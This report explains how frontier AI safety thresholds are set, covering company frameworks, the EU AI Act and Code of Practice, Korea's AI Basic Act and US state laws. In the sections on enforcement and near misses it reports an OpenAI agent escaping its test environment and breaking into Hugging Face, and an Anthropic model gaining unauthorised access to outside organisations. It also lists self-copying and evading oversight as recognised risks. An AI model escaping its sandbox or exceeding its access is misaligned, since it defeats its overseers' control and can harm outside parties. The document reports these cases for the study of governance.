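# Should Safety Thresholds for Frontier AI Models Be Set by Each Country or Globally?

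## What is a safety threshold, and which parts of it could be global?

A safety threshold for artificial intelligence is a line that a government or company draws in advance, together with a duty that applies once a model crosses it. The duty may be to test the model further, add safeguards, hold back its release or stop work altogether. Most thresholds apply to frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A few companies build these models and people around the world use them, but individual governments and the companies themselves set the thresholds.

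### Frontier models and training compute

The frontier moves with every new generation of models, which makes it hard to define in a rule. The companies that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used a relative definition, covering highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed figure for a model's size. Such definitions do not go out of date, but they are not much use to an official who has to decide whether the law covers a model that is still in training.

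Lawmakers have therefore relied on a quantity they can count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers perform while training a model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation (roughly, one addition or multiplication). A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten trillion trillion operations, which ten thousand chips would complete in under twelve days if each sustained a thousand trillion a second. A developer can estimate the total before training starts from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

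Training compute matters because developers have found that training bigger models on more data with more compute improves performance predictably. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern, known as scaling laws. But compute is only a rough stand-in for capability. Better training methods let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations, so a threshold in FLOP can miss a small, dangerous model and catch a large, harmless one. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, describes compute as at best a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

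### Three kinds of threshold

All thresholds have the form "if a model crosses this line, do that". They differ in what they measure, which dam safety can illustrate.

Suppose a country's parliament wants to prevent dams from killing people downstream. It orders inspections of every dam above a certain height, since a farm pond can do little damage. Height determines which dams the rules cover, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular dam is safe. At each large dam, engineers mark the water level at which the operator must open the gates. They base that mark on a decision about how much danger the people in the valley should have to live with, such as a certain yearly chance of a fatal breach. Nobody can read that chance off a gauge, so the engineers work backwards from it to a water level the operator can monitor.

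The height rule corresponds to a **scope threshold**, which decides which models or companies a rule covers. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, above which extra duties apply to general-purpose models.

A **capability threshold** is a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had crossed the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own rules. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level, and the designation required the company to strengthen its safeguards.

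The tolerable chance of a breach is a **harm standard**, also called a risk threshold. It is the amount of harm, or of expected harm, that a rule treats as intolerable. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour.

In AI, capability thresholds largely take the place of the harm standards used in other fields. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that established safety standards define risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Nobody can yet estimate that risk for frontier AI with much confidence, because there is little historical data, failures may have no precedent, and the social effects of a general-purpose tool are hard to model. A tester can, however, check whether a model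 gives usable instructions for making a pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds a compromise because they are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than the risk itself.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes an expert meeting that the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD held at the 2025 AI summit in France. Some participants disputed that the calculation is out of reach, noting that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. Participants also stressed that setting a threshold means deciding how safe is safe enough, which is a value judgement even when the threshold is a number.

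The weakness of the compromise is that the link between crossing a threshold and causing harm has not been established. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, examined the companies' cyber thresholds and concluded that most are not grounded in specific threat models, meaning worked-out accounts of who would attack what, and how. Unlike a dam operator, who knows roughly what happens if the water passes the mark, an AI developer mostly has an informed guess about what happens if a model crosses a threshold.

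### Who draws the lines now

Companies set most capability thresholds in their safety frameworks, which are written policies on how a developer tests for severe risks and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By December 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting development.

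The frameworks cover much the same dangers, chiefly biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, but they set their thresholds differently. The table shows how five companies worded one of their thresholds for biological and similar weapons, as collected by METR ("CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear).

| Company | Who gets the help | To do what | How much help counts |
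|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them | Significant help |
| OpenAI ("High") | Novices with basic relevant training | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Carry out a CBRN threat in set scenarios | Enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
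| Microsoft ("High") | Medium-skilled actors, or experts if the threat is novel | Develop and deliver a CBRN threat | Meaningful uplift |
| Magic | Non-experts, or experts if the threat is novel | Synthesise a viable pandemic agent, or a novel threat | Expert-level guidance |

These thresholds look similar but need different tests. OpenAI's requires a comparison with the tools of 2021, and Google DeepMind's requires an estimate of expected harm, so one experiment would probably not settle both. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, argue that such differences make it hard for outsiders to verify that a model has crossed a threshold, and that without common minimums the companies may race to the bottom.

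Companies can also change the thresholds that they themselves have to follow. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first of these dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that a pause makes sense only if competitors pause too. Williams and Freund note that the old commitment already had an escape clause, and that Anthropic did not lower any existing protection. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising its framework after Astra came near the Critical cyber threshold. A revision does not necessarily weaken a framework, and OpenAI was also adding monitoring that takes about 20% extra compute.

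Legislatures and regulators also set thresholds, but they have tended to fix the scope of the rules and leave the capability thresholds to developers. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that includes their own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Some statutes use numbers to define harm, and their definitions do not always match those of the companies. Anthropic's policy, for example, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, and the company addresses California's definition in a separate compliance document.

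Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that supervises US stockbrokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

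### How governments took up the question in Seoul

The idea that governments might set thresholds jointly dates mainly from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 and 22 May 2024, which followed a first summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Companies made one commitment at Seoul, and ministers made another.

On the first day, the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia had agreed to publish safety frameworks. Each company voluntarily promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, to explain how it had chosen them, and in the extreme not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The companies also agreed to take input on their thresholds, as appropriate, from their "home governments", defined as the governments of the countries where they have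 their headquarters. Under that wording, a government whose citizens use a foreign model has no particular claim to be consulted.

The next day, in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative acknowledged that governments have a role in identifying thresholds, alongside companies, academics and civil society. Their two examples of severe risk were a model that meaningfully helps non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They aimed to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France in early 2025. China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join the agreement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at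 Seoul summit* (2024). One Chinese company, Zhipu, had signed the companies' commitments the day before.

The companies kept their half of the bargain only in part. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, still showed none for six signatories, including four of the original sixteen (Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu). Governments made less progress on their half. In January 2026, twenty months after Seoul, Jackson and colleagues found that nobody had published a single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds of the kind the summit had called for.

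### What experts wanted

The best evidence on what specialists think is the survey by Schuett and colleagues, who worked with the OECD. In September and October 2024 they put 98 statements to members of the OECD's network of AI experts and to other AI researchers. Of 379 people they invited, 166 took part, rating each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On who should set thresholds, the averages were these:

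| Who should set thresholds | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| AI companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The least popular option is fairly close to how capability thresholds are set today. Respondents agreed second most strongly, at 1.54, with the statement that conflicts of interest can influence the setting of thresholds.

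They also clearly supported internationally harmonised thresholds (1.14), though less strongly than thresholds that outsiders can verify (1.56) or that authorities can enforce (1.46). Respondents disagreed with having a single risk threshold for unacceptable risks (−0.67), but that statement was about having one threshold rather than several, not about whether all countries should share the same one. They thought different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, should have different thresholds (1.22).

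The survey has limits. About three-fifths of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, and Schuett and colleagues concede that their questions may have implied that thresholds are a good idea. The survey also predates most of the company frameworks.

### What "global" could mean

The statement on harmonisation asked whether different countries should set thresholds "in similar ways", as much as possible. People who want very different things could agree to that. At least three arrangements might count as global:

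- **One identical rule.** Every country adopts the same line and the same consequence for crossing it. In the dam comparison, the mark is at the same height everywhere.
- **A common floor.** Countries agree on a minimum standard and each may go further. No country lets the water rise above the agreed mark, and a cautious one may open its gates earlier.
- **Shared tests with national lines.** Countries use the same gauge and trust each other's readings, but each decides where its own mark goes.

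Participants in the debate have asked for different items on this list, often in the same words. Anthropic's policy recommends that countries harmonise their rules, including their standards of evidence, to avoid a race to the bottom, which is an argument for a floor. Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit planned to share evaluation datasets and work together on testing guidelines, while noting that testing methods have to allow for cultural and linguistic differences. Their plan comes nearest to a shared gauge. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, asked for "interoperable" thresholds, which need not be identical.

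Each arrangement could apply to scope, capability or harm separately, so the choice between national and global thresholds is several choices. Two countries might agree on how to test a model for help with bioweapons, and on how much help a model can give before it needs safeguards for release, and still disagree about which companies must file reports. Differences in reporting rules are mostly a matter of paperwork and of how many models officials have the staff to examine. If two countries differ on the harm standard, one of them has accepted more danger for its people and possibly its neighbours.

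## Which models and harms do the EU and Korean laws cover?

The EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act both use training compute to help determine which frontier models they cover. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP and Korea's is 10^26, but how each law uses its threshold matters more than the tenfold gap. EU officials can add models that fall below the threshold. In Korea, a model above the threshold must also meet further criteria, and in January 2026 officials there said that no model in the world met them. Both laws describe harms in words and largely leave developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

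### How the EU decides that a model poses systemic risk

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act defines this risk without using figures. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the companies that build on the model.

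The EU market appears in the definition because the Act is single-market legislation. For the same reason, Article 55, which lists the extra duties, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level". This duty would cover a pandemic wherever it began, since it would reach Europe, but probably not a model that distorted an election on another continent and affected nobody in Europe.

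Officials could not apply this definition to a model that is still in training, so Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its developer has used more than 10^25 FLOP in total to train it. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks after the model meets this condition or the provider learns that it will. For a large training run, this deadline can fall well before the model is finished.

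Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption by sending arguments with its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the model keeps its status if the Commission finds the arguments insufficient. *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission's guidelines direct providers to argue from the model's capabilities. A company whose model passed 10^25 FLOP but is far less capable than the leading models therefore has the best case. More companies will be in this position as the leading models improve and the threshold stays the same.

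The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission's questions and answers on the Act list criteria including capability evaluations, the number of users, how well the model scales and what tools it can use. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Strictly, a provider whose small model matches the best ones on benchmarks has to notify the Commission even without a designation, because the legal condition is high capability, and exceeding the compute threshold only creates a presumption of it.

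This arrangement answers part of the complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, since officials can correct misclassifications in either direction. But the corrections depend on what officials know, and a company that trains an unusually efficient model has little reason to volunteer that it has matched the frontier. Article 51 also obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when progress makes that necessary. It can do so by a delegated act (a rule that the Commission adopts itself, subject to objection by the Parliament and member states). The text in force in late July 2026, after a round of amendments to the Act, still had the original threshold of 10^25.

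Once a model has systemic-risk status, its provider must evaluate it with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. These duties apply to any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. They have applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

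### How the Code of Practice deals with harm

Article 55 does not explain when a provider has reduced a risk far enough. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of a voluntary code, written by independent experts and published in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that every signatory must examine:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** The model makes an attack or accident easier, or makes its effects much worse.
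- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, for example by deceiving people or by targeting them individually.

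The Code's list partly overlaps with the companies' own frameworks. It includes manipulation, which most frameworks don't concentrate on. Many frameworks treat automated AI research as a danger in itself, while the Code describes it as a possible source of other risks, especially loss of control.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond the four. The Code gives examples, including major accidents, damage to public mental health, discrimination, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power and harm to animals. A company must consider these, but it decides for itself whether any of them is a systemic risk from its model. Tiers are compulsory for the four listed risks, but for other risks a company may use another criterion where tiers do not suit the risk.

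The tiers are the company's own capability thresholds, and at least one must be above the model's current level. The company lists the safeguards each tier would require and estimates when one of its models will reach a new tier. It then estimates the probability and severity of harm, adds a safety margin for testing errors and for safeguards that people might get around, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the company must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

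The Code therefore has capability thresholds but no harm standard of its own. Signatories can estimate harm by multiplying a range of probabilities by a range of damage in euros, but they can also use a label such as "moderate". Two signatories could reach opposite conclusions about whether equally dangerous models are acceptable and both comply with the Code, provided they justify their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules. The AI Office sees each framework without redactions and receives a report on each model before release, so it can at least compare their conclusions.

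Some of the Code's commitments depend on what other models are available. A company may skip parts of the process, such as outside testing, for a model that is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model". A model that was already on sale when the experts published the chapter can serve as that reference, as long as the company knows enough about its design and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. Similarly, the security commitments do not apply to a model less capable than one whose parameters anyone can download. This is sensible, since there is little point in protecting a model from theft when a more capable one is freely available. But the freely available model could come from any country, so a release outside the EU can lower what is expected under the Code.

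The Code requires signatories to protect their models from theft by, among others, a group roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to a million euros on the operation. This is one of the few places where the Code uses firm numbers.

For harm that has already happened, the Code is much more specific. Signatories must report an incident if their model contributed, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

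- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's parameters or a model copying itself out
- a death
- serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

Under the EU rules, one death is enough to require an incident report, whereas US state laws set the threshold for catastrophic risk at dozens of casualties. The thresholds serve different purposes, since an incident report starts an inquiry and does not by itself make the model unacceptable. Still, the list of reportable incidents is the closest the EU rules come to a common definition of serious harm, and it applies after the harm has occurred.

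CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter's minimum standard goes far beyond current industry practice. The European Commission describes signing as voluntary and reports that most of the relevant providers have signed. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

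On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and information, require access to a model to run its own evaluations, and order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it may fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access, or giving incomplete or misleading answers. The provider has a right to be heard before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine.

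The Commission says it prefers to talk first and to use these powers where dialogue falls short. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

In July, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same summer, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

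The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), a post on a Spanish technology site, reports more than thirty recipients. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded companies that the Commission could restrict or recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, described this as the first threat that the Commission had publicly linked to specific incidents.

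In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions on security, external evaluation and monitoring. The office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which drew on a Euronews report. In November it asked further questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. By 6 December, after four months of enforcement, the office had sent the two companies questions and warnings. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials were still assessing the replies and that formal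 investigations could open that month.

Legal experts also disagree about whether the law covers the incidents at all, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, and Bot Mutiny both noted. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market, and the OpenAI agent was in a test. But Article 55 requires providers to deal with risks that stem from a model's development, and the Code calls for risk management throughout the model's life. If the narrower reading prevails, the most important threshold for this kind of accident would be when the model goes on the market, regardless of its compute.

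The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, also summarised by Uuk, raise a different concern. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. Even the 10^25 threshold, the most objective part of the system, relies on developers reporting their own compute totals.

### How Korea narrows its category

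Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It has three tracks, according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. Generative AI carries transparency duties, "high-impact" AI in sensitive fields such as health care carries wider obligations, and frontier models carry safety requirements. The safety requirements apply to high-performance AI, and they made Korea the first country to put safety obligations for frontier systems into effect by law, according to Jie (2026) in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The EU's duties already applied by then, but the EU is not a country and could not yet enforce them. A system can be both high-performance and high-impact, in which case it must meet both sets of rules, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

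The Act leaves the compute threshold to an Enforcement Decree, the more detailed rules that the government issues under a law. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute. The system must also use the most advanced AI technology of its time and pose risks that could broadly and seriously affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

A system must meet all three criteria in the Korean law, so the technology and risk criteria can only exclude systems. In the EU, the judgement about capability can also bring a model into the category. The table applies both laws to some hypothetical models.

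| Hypothetical model | EU | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ordinary ability | No systemic-risk duties | No safety duties |
| 5 × 10^24 FLOP, ability near the frontier and many users | Commission can designate it | No safety duties |
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed to be covered, and the provider can contest this | No safety duties |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | Presumed to be covered, and the provider can contest this | Covered only if it also meets the criteria on technology and risk |

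Under Korean law, the operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The law has no equivalent of the EU Code's four listed risks, and it describes harm in little more detail than a "broad and serious effect" on life, safety or rights. Like the EU's law, it applies to foreign as well as domestic companies, according to Cooley's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). Some foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea, which can be a law firm, according to The Asia Business Daily.

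When the law took effect, officials said that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria. Yet the research group Epoch AI had estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train its model Grok 4, five times the Korean threshold. Either the ministry did not accept outside estimates like this one, or it thought that such models failed one of the other criteria. Both explanations would leave the ministry a lot of discretion. Models have become far more capable since January, but it is unclear whether the ministry has put any in the category or changed the decree in that time.

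### Why Korea chose a high number

The government's main stated reason was to keep regulation light. Presenting its draft decree in September 2025, the ministry described its approach as "minimum necessary regulation", with a guidance period before any fines, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Enforcement Decree Focuses on Flexibility and Promotion*. The Basic Act is partly meant to promote the industry, and the government wanted to avoid burdening domestic firms that were trying to catch up. A limit of 10^26 leaves almost all of them outside the safety track. California's law uses the same figure, so a company that already tracks compute for one law can use the same count for the other.

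Companies were not satisfied with the draft decree, and comments on it concentrated on its definitions, the transparency and safety duties, and the rules for high-impact AI, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025). The ministry refused calls to suspend the obligations and kept the decree largely as drafted, though it promised flexible enforcement and a pause on fines. In a concession to companies that had found inspections burdensome, it also allowed officials to skip an investigation when they already have enough evidence or when a complaint looks self-interested. IAPP's overview found that the Act gives little detail on how far the obligations go or which companies in the supply chain they bind. That is a problem for a small firm that builds on someone else's model and is unsure whether it counts as the developer.

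Other critics think the law demands too little. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the ministry narrowed the law to as few entities as possible wherever it could not delay it. It cites the 10^26 threshold, which is ten times the EU's, and the ministry's decision not to add to the statutory list of high-risk uses. The criticism is hard to answer for the safety duties, because if no model qualified, they applied to nobody when they took effect, and companies were complaining about duties they might face later.

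The highest fine under the Korean Act is 30 million won, about $20,000, and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores an order to fix the breach. The ministry said it would hold off on fines for at least a year. The EU's maximum fine, at €15 million or more, is several hundred times higher. The Korean fine is negligible for a company the size of Google or OpenAI, so the law could influence such a company only through publicity, the company's wish to keep good relations with the government, or the ministry's orders to stop.

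Korea's modest start has the advantage that the category is already in law and the government can change the threshold by decree, so it can tighten the rule faster than a country that first has to pass a bill. Whether it would do so is a political question, and the government seems reluctant, judging by the decree's history so far.

### What both laws leave out as defence and national security

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. EU treaties leave national security to each member state, so EU legislators could not have taken it over. Korea's Act similarly excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or security, and its decree specifies which systems qualify.

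The words "exclusively" and "only" limit these exclusions. If a company sells a model to the public and an army also uses it, the public version still has to meet the civilian rules. A separate version built solely for a defence ministry is exempt, even if it has the same abilities and fewer safeguards. The laws therefore cover most commercial frontier models but not some of the uses that could do the greatest damage.

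The exclusions also limit what the laws can treat as harm. The EU can regulate risks to "public security", so its Code covers the risk that a model helps a terrorist make a chemical weapon. It has no authority to decide how much offensive cyber ability a member state's own forces should have, or whether a model would give a rival army a dangerous advantage. The United States has used these harms, among others, to justify its own security tests. An EU-wide threshold for them would need the agreement of 27 governments, which are reluctant to give up this power.

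The people who know most about how to build a nuclear or biological weapon often work for security agencies, and much of what they know is secret. The test methods suggested in the Code include "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which replace the secret information with something similar. A company's civilian testers can use such a proxy without knowing how closely it matches the real information, and a regulator without access to that information wouldn't know either.

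## How does the United States define catastrophic and national security risk?

State and federal governments in the United States define dangerous AI differently. Laws in California, New York and Illinois define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The federal government treats dangerous AI as a national security matter and has published no figure for how large a threat has to be. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would replace the state laws or keep them and set a federal minimum, but none had become law by early December 2026.

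### What the states count as a catastrophe

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025. It was the first frontier AI safety law in the country, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it followed a stricter bill that Newsom had vetoed the year before. The law, whose formal name is the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its release of one, will materially contribute to harm above the 50-person or $1 billion line. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

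- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people can easily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

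These conditions exclude many harms. Suppose criminals use a model to write malware, direct the attack themselves and shut down a hospital network, and 60 patients die. The deaths would probably fall outside the definition, because people directed the model throughout and it did not help with any of the four kinds of weapon. Sixty suicides over a year among a chatbot's users would also fall outside it, because they are not a single incident. So would a manipulation campaign that swung an election, although the EU's Code of Practice treats such manipulation as a systemic risk.

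California's definition is broader than the EU's in one respect, because it covers victims anywhere in the world. A developer has to consider a nerve gas attack in Jakarta as well as one in Los Angeles.

The thresholds look more like political choices than calculated results. The bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024 referred to "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. New York then adopted California's figures, mainly because Governor Kathy Hochul wanted the two laws to match. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, because she thought its duties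 were broad and not specific enough. Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as built on one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds.

The 50-person line is also an incomplete harm standard because the state laws, unlike the aviation rule on failures in flight, set a severity but no probability. "Foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of one in ten or one in ten thousand. Crossing the line also doesn't make a model illegal. The line determines which risks developers' frameworks have to address, and developers still choose their own capability thresholds.

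### Which companies the state laws cover

All three laws use a scope threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the same figure as Korea's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the count includes the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial modifications. The figure comes from an October 2023 order in which President Biden required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than that amount. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

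Any company that trains such a model has some duties, such as publishing a report when it releases the model. The heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that about five to eight companies meet both criteria, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

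| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 1 January 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |

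The audit is the largest difference. Illinois's law requires a large developer to hire an independent third party every year to assess its compliance, and to publish the report with sensitive parts removed, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. Cooley sees this as a shift from requiring companies to document how they manage risk to requiring them to show that their processes work. This helps outsiders, who otherwise have only the company's word. But an auditor who checks compliance does not necessarily judge whether the company's thresholds are sensible, so a developer could pass by setting lenient thresholds and following them.

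The laws are much weaker on near misses. California requires developers to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July, an OpenAI agent escaped and broke into Hugging Face. California would require a report of a similar escape only on other grounds, for example if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk.

New York has at least given officials a way to learn from experience. From 2028, an office in its financial regulator must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents and any changes it recommends to the law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

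### How Washington deals with security risk

The federal government has no statute of this kind. Its main technical body is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under its earlier name, the US AI Safety Institute, it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that let it test major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025 and told it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

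An executive order in June 2026 provided for companies to voluntarily give the government access to frontier models before release. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord with the White House. The accord binds at most the companies that signed it, while the state laws apply to any firm that trains a large enough model and does business in the state.

The US government therefore has a list of subjects that concern it but has published no threshold for any of them. Officials can test whether a model helps people find software flaws or make a pathogen, but developers do not know in advance how much help would lead officials to object.

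One reason to keep it that way is that some of the relevant knowledge is secret, and a precise line could show an adversary what the government fears most or what its testers can detect. Another is that it leaves officials free to react to a danger nobody had listed. The hospital attack in the earlier example falls outside the state definition, but federal officials could still treat a model that makes such attacks easy as a security risk.

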